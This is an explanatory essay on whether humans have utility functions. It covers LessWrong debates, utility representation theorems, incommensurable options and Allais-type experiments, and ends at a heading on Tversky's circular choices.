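# Do humans have a utility function? The claim that they do not, and the argument that every computable agent must

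## What the dispute is about

A utility function assigns a real number to each option, with higher numbers for the options an agent prefers. In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in observations and acts on them, such as a person, an animal or a program. Economists use utility functions to model consumers and firms, decision theorists use them to define rational choice, and some AI researchers use them to specify what a machine should pursue. Philosophers, psychologists and writers on internet forums have long disagreed about whether humans have utility functions.

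Those who say humans have no utility function point to how people choose. People's preferences are sometimes circular, and people change how much they value a thing for reasons unrelated to it. *Humans don't generally have utility functions*, a post on LessWrong (a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence), gives the example of a toaster that people value more when a pricier toaster is next to it. If people choose this way, no assignment of numbers to the goods they end up with, however complicated, will reproduce their choices, and so they have no utility function.

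Those who say humans do have a utility function start from the premise that a human is a physical system. As far as anyone can tell, a large enough program could reproduce what a physical system does. For any agent that a program can reproduce, one can write down a utility function that the agent's behaviour maximises perfectly. On their view, humans therefore have a utility function, and the experiments can only show that it is odd.

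These claims mostly don't contradict each other, although they appear to, because the two sides assign utility numbers to different things, as an example about lunch shows.

Suppose a woman wants jam after a peanut butter sandwich and peanut butter after a jam sandwich. A sceptic who defines the options as "jam" and "peanut butter" finds that no utility function u fits her choices, because one choice requires u(jam) > u(peanut butter) and the next requires u(peanut butter) > u(jam). A defender includes the previous sandwich in each option. If "jam after peanut butter" and "peanut butter after jam" have utility 1, and repeating either spread has utility 0, her choices always maximise utility.

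The defender is right in this case, and standard theory supports this. In the chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the author has no general preference between coffee and beer, because the choice depends on the hour, the food and the weather. The description of an option therefore has to include "everything that matters to the agent", a phrase from the economist Kenneth Arrow. A commenter on Qiaochu Yuan's *Against utility functions* (2014) gave the example of a robot car whose only goal is to drive as many miles as possible. It seeks fuel when its tank is empty but not when it is full, which is consistent with that goal.

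It is hard to know when to stop redescribing outcomes to make choices fit a utility function. The same commenter imagined someone who keeps paying to swap an apple for an orange and back again, without ever eating either. That looks like a real inconsistency, unless the person is doing it to annoy the other trader. In that case, a longer description of the outcome ("an orange, got by being annoying") makes the choices consistent with a utility function again. Another case in that thread is a man who wants a relationship whenever he is single and wants to be single whenever he is in one. One participant thought this was a true contradiction, because the man would not endorse his own past choices and might well take a pill to stop the flip-flopping. Another asked how it differed from alternating between sleep and waking. The first replied that you would have to talk to the man to find out.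 That seems right, and if so, choices alone can't settle the matter, because the record of what he did is the same on both readings.

### The terms

An *outcome* is a result the agent obtains, such as eating a jam sandwich. A *preference relation* is a record of which of any two options an agent ranks at least as high as the other; for example, jam above peanut butter, peanut butter above dry bread, and jam above dry bread. Davies (2007), in *Decision Behavior*, gives the formal link between such a record and a utility function. Write xPy for "the agent strictly prefers x to y". The relation P on a set X of outcomes is representable in utility if and only if there is a function u from X to the real numbers such that

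xPy exactly when u(x) > u(y).

For the three lunches, u(jam) = 2, u(peanut butter) = 1 and u(dry bread) = 0 would work, and so would 100, 1 and 0. When only the order of the numbers matters, the utility is *ordinal*, and it makes no sense to ask whether the woman likes jam twice as much as peanut butter.

The gaps between utilities start to matter once chance is involved. A *gamble* is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a coin flip between jam and dry bread. Its *expected utility* is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If jam has utility 2, peanut butter 1 and dry bread 0, the coin flip has an expected utility of ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1. That is the same as a certain peanut butter sandwich, so an agent who maximises expected utility doesn't care which she gets. If the utilities are 100, 1 and 0 instead, the flip has an expected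 utility of 50 and she takes it. Both sets of numbers put the three sandwiches in the same order, but they lead to different choices about the gamble. We can still multiply all the utilities by the same positive number, or add the same number to each, without changing how any gambles are ranked.

A person can therefore fail to have a utility function in two ways. Her ranking of sure things may be circular. Or that ranking may be orderly, but her choices among gambles may not fit any probability-weighted average of utilities. She then has an ordinal utility function but is not an expected utility maximiser. Writers on both sides do not consistently distinguish the two cases.

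Economists now start with a person's preferences and use numbers to represent them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this approach to a reaction against an older idea of utility as an amount of pleasure. Economists in the 1930s wanted to remove that psychology from their subject and argued for keeping only the order of preferences. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, devised ways to derive utilities from preferences so that the sizes of the differences between utilities are also meaningful. Theorists still construct this kind of utility to match a preference ordering, so they can ascribe a utility function to someone without finding a quantity of satisfaction inside that person. The ordering must meet certain conditions, called axioms, and much of the evidence against human utility functions consists of people violating them.

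The defenders' argument uses three more terms, from computer science. A *history* is the full sequence of an agent's actions and observations, such as "saw jam and peanut butter, took jam, saw them again, took peanut butter". An *agent function*, which machine learning researchers call a policy, is the rule that gives the agent's next action for every sequence of past actions and observations, for example "take whichever spread you didn't have last time, and jam if this is the first time". A function is *computable* if a program that always finishes can work it out. The rule about spreads is computable. The rule "take jam if the computer program you are given will eventually halt, and peanut butter if it will run for ever" is not computable, because Alan Turing proved that no program can tell in every case whether a given program will halt.

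### Three meanings of "has a utility function"

The claim that an agent has a utility function may mean that the agent's preferences over outcomes fit one. Economists use the term in this sense, and Davies defines it this way. Such a function gives each outcome a number that doesn't depend on how the outcome came about or which other options were available. The claim can be false in this sense, because an agent's preferences may not fit any such function.

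A second meaning is that the agent's behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. The utility of a history may depend on everything the agent did and saw, including which options it had.

The first can be false while the second is true. Take an agent that meets one pair of spreads a day, remembers nothing of earlier days, and always chooses like this:

| Offered | Takes | Utility over outcomes would need | Utility over histories can say |
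|---|---|---|---|
| Jam or honey | Jam | u(jam) > u(honey) | Taking jam here: 1. Taking honey here: 0 |
| Honey or peanut butter | Honey | u(honey) > u(peanut butter) | Taking honey here: 1. Taking peanut butter here: 0 |
| Peanut butter or jam | Peanut butter | u(peanut butter) > u(jam) | Taking peanut butter here: 1. Taking jam here: 0 |

The first two rows together give u(jam) > u(peanut butter), and the third row gives the opposite, so no utility function over these outcomes, ordinal or otherwise, can represent the agent's choices. The trick that worked for the lunch-eater doesn't help either, because this agent has no previous sandwich to be tired of. The right-hand column is a function over histories, so it can give jam 1 in the first row and 0 in the third, and the agent always maximises it.

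The third meaning is that the agent's brain or program computes a utility function and uses it to choose. A chess program that scores the positions it could reach and plays towards the highest score has a utility function in this sense. A machine with the fixed rule "take jam if there is any" does not, although its choices fit a utility function over outcomes. A program may also compute utilities but, when short of time, take shortcuts that make its choices inconsistent. It then has a utility function in this third sense, even though no utility function over outcomes fits its behaviour.

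*a confusion about preference orderings*, another forum post, discusses an agent that is content to travel from A to B to C and back to A for ever. Its preferences might be circular, or it might simply like a world in which it makes that tour. The post replies that in the usual theory of planning, one states the agent's preferences first, and the agent then plans from them. Preferences inferred from each step of the tour only restate what the planning produced. Economists faced a version of this problem in the 1930s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, even those who wanted to remove psychology from economics still took preferences to be people's actual evaluations, not after-the-fact rationalisations of their behaviour.

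### How the exchange arose

The argument on LessWrong took its present shape in February 2010, when Kaj Sotala (2010) published *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*. Sotala granted that one could in principle model a person's preferences with an "insanely complex utility function", but objected that one can model them in endlessly many other ways and that this way is misleading. He wrote that utility functions suit the design of an AI because we want an AI to have stable preferences and to be immune to Dutch books (sets of bets that look acceptable one by one but together guarantee a loss). He argued that humans lack these properties. He recommended looking instead at psychological models in which a decision builds up over time as attention shifts between the possible consequences.

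Tim Tyler answered in the comments that one can easily convert any computable model of an agent into a utility-based one by assigning utility 1 to the action the agent will take and 0 to every other action. One commenter objected that utilities belong to outcomes, not decisions. Another said that the result was not a model at all, since one has to know the action before one can work out its utility. Sotala accepted that the conversion was possible but asked what anyone gained by it, given that "it'd still be the underlying model we'd be mainly interested in". Tyler replied that a framework general enough to fit every agent lets one compare a human with a machine, or one kind of machine with another.

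Tyler also conceded in that thread that his construction does not refute someone who holds that a human is a utility maximiser but not an *expected* utility maximiser. He thought the stronger description fit humans too, but he had no equally neat demonstration of it. Later discussions tend to omit this concession.

*Humans don't generally have utility functions* argues from circular preferences. Tyler commented more bluntly that the post was "all wrong" because a utility function can closely model the actions of any computable agent. Another commenter replied that attaching payoffs to actions instead of outcomes was in some sense "cheating", and that without such a trick only rational agents fit a utility function. Tyler thought it was ordinary practice, since an agent has to value its possible actions to pick one. The two then traded textbook and dictionary definitions of "utility" and gave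 up. Tyler was right about functions that assign values to actions, and the other commenter was right about functions that assign values to outcomes.

Daniel Dewey's paper *Learning What to Value* (2011) gave Tyler's side a formal statement to cite. Dewey was writing about how to design very intelligent artificial agents that learn from experience what to value. An early version of the paper claimed that any agent can be rewritten as a maximiser of utility over its history of interaction, and included a proof a few lines long. Tyler took this claim to cover humans.

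*We Don't Have a Utility Function*, a LessWrong post of April 2013, denied that humans have a utility function, either in the sense of consistent behaviour or in the sense of an explicit function they try to maximise. This rejects the first and third meanings above but does not address the second. The post added that people are confused about what they want, and that even values which feel fundamental can change in response to argument. In June 2014 Yuan proposed that people stop talking about utility functions when discussing the ethics of human conduct. He thought the idea was at best a metaphor that sometimes helps, and at worst led people who believed they knew their own utility function to say or do bizarre things.

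One reply to Yuan was that a utility function is more than a metaphor, because any consistent preference ordering that respects probability must have that structure. Yuan answered that the theorem behind this relies on hidden assumptions that real agents constantly violate, such as knowing probabilities to arbitrary precision and computing utilities in time to act. Another commenter objected that the theorem assumes neither, and that these are requirements for an agent that consults an explicit utility function. The commenter was correct about this. Yuan was attacking the third meaning of "utility function", while the original reply had defended the first meaning.

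LessWrong's *Utility Functions* page, which collects the forum's posts on the subject, now mostly supports the sceptics. It defines utility functions over outcomes and says they "do not work very well in practice for individual humans", though they can be useful for humans in groups, as in economics. The posts it lists run to 2026 and include Ihor Kendiukhov's *On The Independence Axiom* (March 2026), which discusses one of the conditions that expected utility requires.

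## When preferences can be represented by a utility function

A utility function can represent a person's preferences over a finite list of outcomes if and only if those preferences meet two conditions. *Completeness* requires that, for any two outcomes, she ranks one above the other or ranks them equal. *Transitivity* requires that if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she also ranks A at least as high as C. Anyone who denies that she has a utility function over those outcomes must therefore say which condition she breaks.

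### Finite lists

The notation x ≿ y means that she ranks x at least as high as y. The utility of each option x can be defined as the number of options y on the list for which x ≿ y, including x itself. If she likes jam best, likes peanut butter and honey equally, and likes dry bread least, then jam gets 4, peanut butter and honey get 3 each, and dry bread gets 1.

To see that this always works, take any two options x and y. If x ≿ y, then by transitivity every option counted for y is also counted for x, so u(x) ≥ u(y). Now suppose x ≿ y is false. Then y ≿ x by completeness, so every option counted for x is also counted for y. The count for y also includes y itself, which the count for x does not, so u(y) > u(x). Hence x ≿ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y), and u represents her preferences.

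No utility function can represent cyclic preferences. For the agent that took jam over honey, honey over peanut butter and peanut butter over jam, u(jam) would have to be greater than itself. The counting recipe gives all three spreads a utility of 2, because each is at least as good as itself and one other, and so wrongly represents the agent as indifferent between them.

The proof also works for infinite lists, as long as the options can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. We give option n a weight of 1/2ⁿ and add up the weights instead of counting the options. The total never exceeds 1, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

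### A complete and transitive ranking with no utility function

When the options are uncountable, meaning too many to put in a numbered list, the two conditions do not guarantee a utility function. The standard counterexample is a *lexicographic* preference, which ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. A patient might care first about how long she will live, and about money only when two treatments offer exactly the same length of life. If each treatment is a pair of real numbers (life, money), she prefers (a, b) to (c, d) when a > c, or when a = c and b > d. She can rank any two pairs, and her ranking is transitive.

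Suppose some utility function u represented her preferences. For every length of life a, she prefers (a, 1) to (a, 0), so there is a gap on the number line between u(a, 0) and u(a, 1). Now take a longer life a′. She prefers (a′, 0) to (a, 1), because she puts life first, so the gap for a′ lies entirely above the gap for a. The gaps for different lengths of life therefore never overlap. Every gap contains at least one rational number (a fraction of whole numbers), so we could pick a different rational for each real number a. We can number the rationals 1, 2, 3 and so on, so we could number the reals too. Georg Cantor proved that this is impossible, so u cannot exist.

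Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that one further condition, continuity, rules out such cases. If a person's preferences over bundles of goods, in any amounts from zero upwards, are complete, transitive and *continuous*, then a continuous utility function represents them. Continuity means that if a series of bundles gets closer and closer to x, and she ranks every bundle in the series at least as high as y, then she ranks x at least as high as y too, and likewise with "at most as high". The patient's preferences are not continuous. She prefers an extra day of life to £1,000, and also an extra half-day, an extra third of a day and so on, but she prefers £1,000 to the limit of that series, which is no extra life and no money.

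This is a poor reason to say that actual people lack utility functions, because nobody distinguishes infinitely many lengths of life. If the patient counts life in whole days and money in whole pounds up to a million, the function 1,000,001 × days + pounds represents her preferences exactly. Hibbard (2015) writes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that utility functions can express any complete and transitive preferences among outcomes. This is false in general but true for finite sets of outcomes, and Hibbard also argues for defining AI systems over finite sets only.

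### What the axioms for gambles add

Everything so far gives only the order of the options. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern obtained more by asking how a person ranks gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry by the philosopher Lara Buchak, lists four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to gambles. The others are, for any gambles L, M and N:

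- Continuity: if she ranks L at least as high as M, and M at least as high as N, there is a probability p at which she is indifferent between M and a gamble that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.
- Independence: for any p above zero, she ranks L at least as high as M exactly when she ranks "L with probability p, otherwise N" at least as high as "M with probability p, otherwise N".

If she meets all four, there is a utility function u over outcomes such that she always ranks gambles by expected utility. For a gamble that gives outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, that is

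EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Any other function that represents the preferences in this way is u multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Buchak compares this with converting Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32.

We can construct the utilities from her preferences by assigning 1 to her best outcome, jam, and 0 to her worst, dry bread. By continuity, there is some chance of jam (with dry bread otherwise) that she finds exactly as good as a sure peanut butter sandwich. If that chance is 70%, peanut butter gets a utility of 0.7. If she is then offered a coin flip between peanut butter and dry bread, independence implies that she won't mind if the peanut butter is replaced with the 70% chance of jam. The flip becomes a 35% chance of jam, and its expected utility is 0.35. Every gamble can be reduced to some chance of jam in this way, and by independence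 she prefers a larger chance to a smaller one.

Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem in 1954 for people who are not given probabilities. If their preferences meet a longer list of axioms, those preferences yield both a utility function and a set of personal probabilities.

People disagree about which axiom is least plausible. One participant in a LessWrong discussion found continuity harder to accept than independence. They asked what probability of a broken arm would make anyone exactly indifferent to taking a gamble that otherwise pays a million dollars. Someone who gives an outcome infinite value, as Pascal did with eternal life, also violates continuity. But most alternatives to expected utility theory drop independence.

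### Preferences that break only independence

Suppose a woman's preferences over gambles are complete, transitive, and continuous in Debreu's sense, but violate independence. By Debreu's theorem, some function still gives every gamble a number, with higher numbers for the gambles she prefers. (Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom is too weak to guarantee this without independence.) She has a utility function over gambles, but the number for a gamble is not the average of the utilities of its outcomes.

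Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is an example. To value a gamble, list its outcomes from worst, x₁, to best, xₙ. Start with the utility of the worst, and add each step up from there, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that far:

REU = u(x₁) + r(p(x₂ or better)) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(p(xₙ)) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person gives a chance of doing better than the worst outcome less weight than its probability, which makes them cautious.

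Suppose r(p) = p², and her utilities are 1 for jam, 0.7 for peanut butter and 0 for dry bread. A sure peanut butter sandwich is worth 0.7. An 80% chance of jam, with dry bread otherwise, is worth 0.8² = 0.64, so she chooses the peanut butter. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether she gets her choice. On heads she gets jam whatever she chose, and on tails she gets what she chose. If she chooses peanut butter, the gamble is worth 0.7 + 0.5² × 0.3 = 0.775. If she chooses the risky option, her total chance of jam is 90%, so the gamble is worth 0.9² = 0.81, and she prefers it. Adding the same chance of jam to both options has reversed her ranking, which violates independence. No utilities for the three sandwiches would make her an expected utility maximiser, because her first choice requires u(peanut butter) to be greater than 0.8 × u(jam) + 0.2 × u(dry bread), and her second requires it to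 be less.

Maurice Allais found a pattern like this in people's choices in the 1950s. In *Risk and Rationality*, Buchak argues that choosing this way is rational. She does not redescribe the outcomes to make the choices fit the standard theory.

Other theories drop precise probabilities. Suppose a woman can bet on two tennis matches. She knows that the players in the first are evenly matched, and knows nothing about the players in the second. She prefers to bet on the first match, whichever player she has to back. No precise probabilities fit this preference, because the two players' chances in each match must add up to 1, so the players in the second match can't both have a chance below 0.5. One proposed rule values each bet at its lowest expected utility across all the probabilities she regards as possible. If winning has utility 1 and losing has utility 0, a bet on the first match is then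 worth 0.5 and a bet on the second is worth 0. Adam Elga and Johan Gustafsson argue, in *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking* (2026), that people who treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones can be led through trades in which they lose something and gain nothing. Even so, this rule gives every bet a number, so she too has a utility function over gambles.

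### The 2026 debate about independence

In *On The Independence Axiom*, Ihor Kendiukhov compared the independence axiom with Euclid's parallel postulate. Mathematicians tried for two thousand years to derive that postulate from the others, until János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky showed that geometry works without it. Kendiukhov thinks decision theory also works without independence, and that people who violate the axiom may be choosing well.

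In his view, the best argument for independence is a 1988 result by Peter Hammond. If a person always carries out her plans, and at each point considers only what can still happen, she must satisfy independence. The woman with the sandwiches, for example, plans before the toss to take the risky option. Once the coin lands tails, the jam she would have got on heads is no longer possible, and she prefers the sure peanut butter. She must then either abandon her plan or carry it out against her present preference.

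Kendiukhov thinks she should carry out the plan, a policy that Edward McClennen called *resolute choice*. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in the comments that she would then be acting against her preferences at the moment of choice, unless she had changed them, and then she would no longer be defending the ones she started with. Kendiukhov answered that a person may have preferences about whole plans, and that those don't change when the coin lands. This answer is consistent, but it changes what she values. If what she wants on tails depends on what would have happened on heads, a utility function over sandwiches won't describe her, even after the toss.

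Thornley also pointed out that several of the theories Kendiukhov cited against independence, including Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's prospect theory, are meant to describe how people choose, not how they should. That is a fair objection to an argument about rationality, but descriptive theories are more relevant to whether humans maximise expected utility.

Much of the thread was about redescribing outcomes. Thornley argued that winning nothing after turning down a sure million brings extra disappointment, so it is a different outcome from winning nothing in a long-shot lottery, and people who treat the two differently don't break independence. Kendiukhov replied that if one may add any feeling or circumstance to an outcome, no behaviour could break the axiom. He was attacking the version of the axiom in which outcomes are things like money or years of life. A third participant proposed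 testing the disappointment explanation by giving the winnings to a charity and never telling the chooser what it received. Nobody in that exchange knew of such an experiment.

Kendiukhov's favourite example was less successful. *Ergodicity economics*, a programme led by the physicist Ole Peters, judges a gamble by how fast one person's wealth grows if she keeps taking it. A gamble with an even chance of gaining 50% or losing 40% yields an average gain of 5% a round. But a win followed by a loss multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so if she stakes everything each time, she loses about 5% a round in the long run. She is right to refuse, but her refusal is not evidence against independence. As one participant pointed out, someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth would also refuse, and she satisfies independence by construction. Kendiukhov answered that the two approaches differ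 when gains add up instead of multiplying, since Peters's approach then ignores risk. Another participant thought that an approach with different rules for different kinds of gamble couldn't compare gambles across kinds, and so would violate completeness instead. Economists also dispute the programme, and its critics maintain in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* that its defenders have not answered them.

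### Options that a person does not rank

Philosophers who deny that people have utility functions mostly attack completeness, arguing that a person may fail to prefer either of two options without being indifferent between them. Such options are usually called "incommensurable", although philosophers have used the word for "a jumble of loosely related ideas" (Chang 2013, *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*).

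Their main argument uses a small improvement. Joseph Raz gave the example of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Suppose she prefers neither career. If she were indifferent between them, any improvement to one should make her prefer it. Now suppose the lawyer's salary rises from £80,000 to £81,000. She prefers law with the raise to law without it, but still has no preference between law with the raise and the clarinet. A utility function would have to make u(clarinet) equal to both u(law) and u(law with the raise), which is impossible because u(law with the raise) is greater than u(law).

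One can avoid this conclusion by defining indifference as the absence of a preference. Completeness then holds by definition, but transitivity fails, so she still has no utility function over careers. She is indifferent between law and the clarinet, and between the clarinet and law with the raise, but not between the two legal careers.

Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, trace versions of this argument about preferences to Savage in 1954 and Duncan Luce in 1958. Raz and most later philosophers wrote about which option is better, not which one a person prefers.

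Raz held that two options can't be compared when neither is better and they are not equally good, and that reason then permits either choice. A husband offered a large sum to leave his wife for a month will typically be indignant. Raz thought that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what it takes to be capable of such a relationship. He did not conclude that companionship is worth more, since then anyone who gave it up for money would be acting against reason. Ruth Chang objected that this account seems to make incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

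Chang herself thinks that such options are comparable, and that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being *on a par*. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. To argue that they are still comparable, Chang imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. Chang claims that a small difference of a single kind can't make two artists incomparable when they were comparable before. Mozart is therefore comparable with each sculptor back up the line, including Michelangelo.

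Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objected that Chang's argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable with". By similar steps one can argue that a single grain of sand is a heap, since taking one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being one. The objection is serious because Chang's argument requires that a small change never makes comparable things incomparable. But whether Raz or Chang is right hardly matters for utility functions. If a person's preferences have the structure that either account describes, they can't be represented by giving each career a single number.

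Facts about value may not carry over to preferences. Wlodek Rabinowicz defines two options as on a par when it is rational to prefer the first and also rational to prefer the second. On this definition, a woman could prefer law to the clarinet, and have complete preferences and a utility function, while accepting that someone else could just as reasonably prefer the clarinet. An argument that the careers are on a par therefore doesn't show that she lacks a utility function. For that, one has to show that she herself has no ranking of them.

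### Vagueness and ignorance

John Broome and others reply that "better" is merely vague, and that the careers are not incommensurable. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs won't settle whether they are. In the same way, it may be neither true nor false that law is better than the clarinet. Broome also argued that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability, but Andersson and Hsieh report that philosophers have found many counterexamples to a principle this argument relies on. The simpler reply doesn't depend on that argument. Applied to preferences, though, it doesn't give the woman a definite utility function, because her vague ranking could be made precise in many ways, each with its own utility function, and nothing about her would determine which one was hers.

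Another reply is that she does rank the careers but doesn't know what her ranking is. She could then treat her own values as one more thing she is uncertain about, and choose the career with the higher expected utility. This may explain why she hesitates, but it explains less well why the raise doesn't help. However unsure she is, she would still have an estimate of each career's expected utility. If the two estimates were exactly equal, an extra £1,000 would give her a preference, and if they weren't, she would already have one. The reply works better if she is still thinking and has no settled estimates yet.

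### Sets of utility functions

Robert Aumann proved in 1962 that much of the theory holds without completeness. If a person's preferences over gambles are incomplete but meet suitable versions of the other axioms, at least one utility function gives A a higher expected utility than B whenever she prefers A to B, and gives the two equal expected utility whenever she is indifferent. The reverse doesn't hold, because A may also have the higher expected utility when she neither prefers one gamble nor is indifferent between them.

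For a finite list of sure outcomes, we can build a function like this by giving each option one point for itself and one for every other option she ranks equal to or below it. Law with the raise gets 2, because she ranks plain law below it. Plain law and the clarinet get 1 each. The function puts the two legal careers in the right order, but it also puts law with the raise above the clarinet, which is a preference she doesn't have.

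To represent her exactly, one can use several utility functions at once:

| Career | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 1 | 1 |
| Law with the raise | 2 | 2 |
| Clarinet | 0 | 3 |

She prefers one career to another exactly when it has the higher number in both columns. Law with the raise has the higher number in both, so she prefers it to law without the raise. The two functions rank the clarinet and law differently, so she has no preference between them. More generally, incomplete preferences can be represented by the set of all utility functions that fit them in Aumann's sense. If her preferences were complete, that set would contain a single function, apart from changes of scale.

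Allowing preferences to be incomplete can also remove a cycle. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Peter Eckersley recommends this for machines that make high-stakes decisions about human lives, because ethicists have found sets of attractive principles that together rank possible populations in a cycle. He proved that withdrawing one ranking is never enough to remove the cycle. Suppose someone prefers jam to honey, honey to peanut butter and peanut butter to jam, and then decides that she can't compare peanut butter and jam. Her other two preferences still imply, by transitivity, that she prefers jam to peanut butter, so she has to give up at least two of the three.

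Hibbard writes that incomplete preferences don't support the choice of a most preferred outcome. That is true of the three careers, but the woman can still avoid plain law and take either of the others, since she prefers no other career to either one. Philosophers disagree about which options she may choose in such cases. One rule permits any option that ranks highest under at least one function in her set. A looser rule, which Aumann suggested, permits any option as long as she prefers no other to it. If one function ranks A above B above C, and another ranks C above B above A, the looser rule permits B, although neither function ranks it highest.

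Gambles make the choice harder, as Caspar Hare showed in 2010. A coin toss could decide the woman's career. Under plan X, she gets law with the raise on heads and a slightly improved clarinet career on tails. Under plan Y, she gets the plain clarinet career on heads and plain law on tails. Every utility function in her set ranks X above Y, because X offers the same two careers at the same odds, each a little better. Yet whichever way the coin lands, she doesn't prefer what X gives her to what Y gives her. Some decision rules require her to choose X, and others permit Y.

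Even where the rules agree, her choices may not fit any utility function over outcomes. Suppose she picks the clarinet over law with the raise on Monday, and plain law over the clarinet on Tuesday. Neither choice goes against her preferences, and each is best under some function in her set. But a single function that fit both choices would need u(law) ≥ u(clarinet) ≥ u(law with the raise), which contradicts her preference for law with the raise over plain law. A utility function over histories can fit both choices because it can assign the clarinet different values on the two days.

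## Experiments on choices between pairs and gambles

Much of the evidence that people do not maximise expected utility goes back to two choices that Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. The first was between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second was between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million. Many people take the certain 100 million in the first and the 10% chance of 500 million in the second, but no expected utility maximiser would make both choices.

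Mongin (2019), who reconstructed the 1952 Paris conference behind the example, describes Allais's argument as normative, meaning it was about how people ought to choose. Theorists began to treat the example as experimental evidence against expected utility, and the independence axiom in particular, only in the late 1970s.

### The Allais choices

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky gave 72 people a version with smaller sums. The money was imaginary and in Israeli pounds, at a time when a typical Israeli family earned about 3,000 pounds a month.

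| Choice | Option | Share who took it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 for certain | 82% |
| 1 | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 18% |
| 2 | 34% chance of 2,400, otherwise nothing | 17% |
| 2 | 33% chance of 2,500, otherwise nothing | 83% |

Take someone who chose with the majority both times, and set the utility of winning nothing at 0. If she maximises expected utility, her first choice requires

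u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500) + 0.66 × u(2,400).

Subtracting 0.66 × u(2,400) from both sides leaves

0.34 × u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500).

Her second choice requires the opposite, so no utilities for the three amounts can fit both choices. The second pair of options is the first pair with a 66% chance of 2,400 removed from each option. Under the independence axiom, removing it should not change her preference.

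This counts against expected utility over amounts of money, but not against an ordinal utility function over gambles, since her choices contain no cycle.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's alternative is *prospect theory*, in which people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. Losses count for more than equal gains, and people weight each outcome by a distorted version of its probability. In the revised theory of Tversky and Kahneman (1992), a gamble that pays x with probability p, a smaller gain y with probability q, and otherwise nothing has the value

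V = w(p + q) × v(y) + w(p) × [v(x) − v(y)].

Here v gives the value of a gain, and w is the distorted probability. For gains, this has the same form as Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, except that w is estimated from people's choices. With the 1992 estimates, w(0.33) = 0.334, w(0.34) = 0.339 and w(0.99) = 0.912. If we set v(2,400) at 1, v(2,500) is about 1.037.

The risky option in the first choice is then worth 0.912 + 0.334 × 0.037 = 0.924, so she takes the certain 2,400, which is worth 1. In the second choice, the chance of 2,500 is worth 0.334 × 1.037 = 0.346 and the chance of 2,400 is worth 0.339, so she takes the chance of 2,500. The weight falls by almost 0.09 when the probability drops from certainty to 99%, but by only 0.005 when it drops from 34% to 33%.

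Someone who chooses like this has a utility function over gambles as long as their reference point stays fixed, but it changes. Kahneman and Tversky told one group to imagine that they had been given 1,000 pounds, then offered them another 500 for certain or an even chance of another 1,000. A second group imagined that they had been given 2,000, and chose between a certain loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both groups were choosing between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. In the first group 84% took the certain amount, but in the second only 31% did.

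This result is a bigger problem for the claim that humans have a utility function than the Allais choices are. A utility function over final amounts, or over gambles on final amounts, assigns the options the same utilities in both groups. Unless the groups happened to have very different tastes, no such function, even an ordinal one, fits their choices. A function over gains and losses can still fit them.

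### How well the Allais pattern holds up

Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the 1979 study in 2020 with 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing little except the currencies. The original results replicated for 94% of the questions, though the effects were often weaker.

The Allais pattern depends heavily on how experimenters set up the choices. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, pooled 81 experiments from 29 studies and called it "a fragile empirical finding". It tends to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical, when the middle payoff is close to the highest, and when experimenters state each gamble as a simple list of probabilities. When the risky gambles split their probability equally between the lowest and highest payoffs, people tend to show the reverse pattern. The reverse pattern also violates independence,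 so the fragility of the Allais pattern supports expected utility less than it might seem to.

Random error is a more serious worry. In another of Kahneman and Tversky's questions, 80% of 95 people preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. When the experimenters cut both chances to a quarter, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. This switch, which economists call the common ratio effect, violates expected utility theory. But McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues showed in 2024 that an expected utility maximiser who makes random mistakes can seem to produce the same effect. The difference in expected utility between the options is four times smaller in the second pair, so mistakes of the same size bring her choices closer to 50–50. When the researchers asked people to put a value on gambles instead of choosing between them, they found no systematic effect.

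Economists disagree about this result because people's mistakes can also bias valuation tasks. But such mistakes can only move a person's choices towards an even split, not past it, so a shift from 80% of a group choosing the safer option to 35% is hard to explain by mistakes alone.

### Tversky's circular choices

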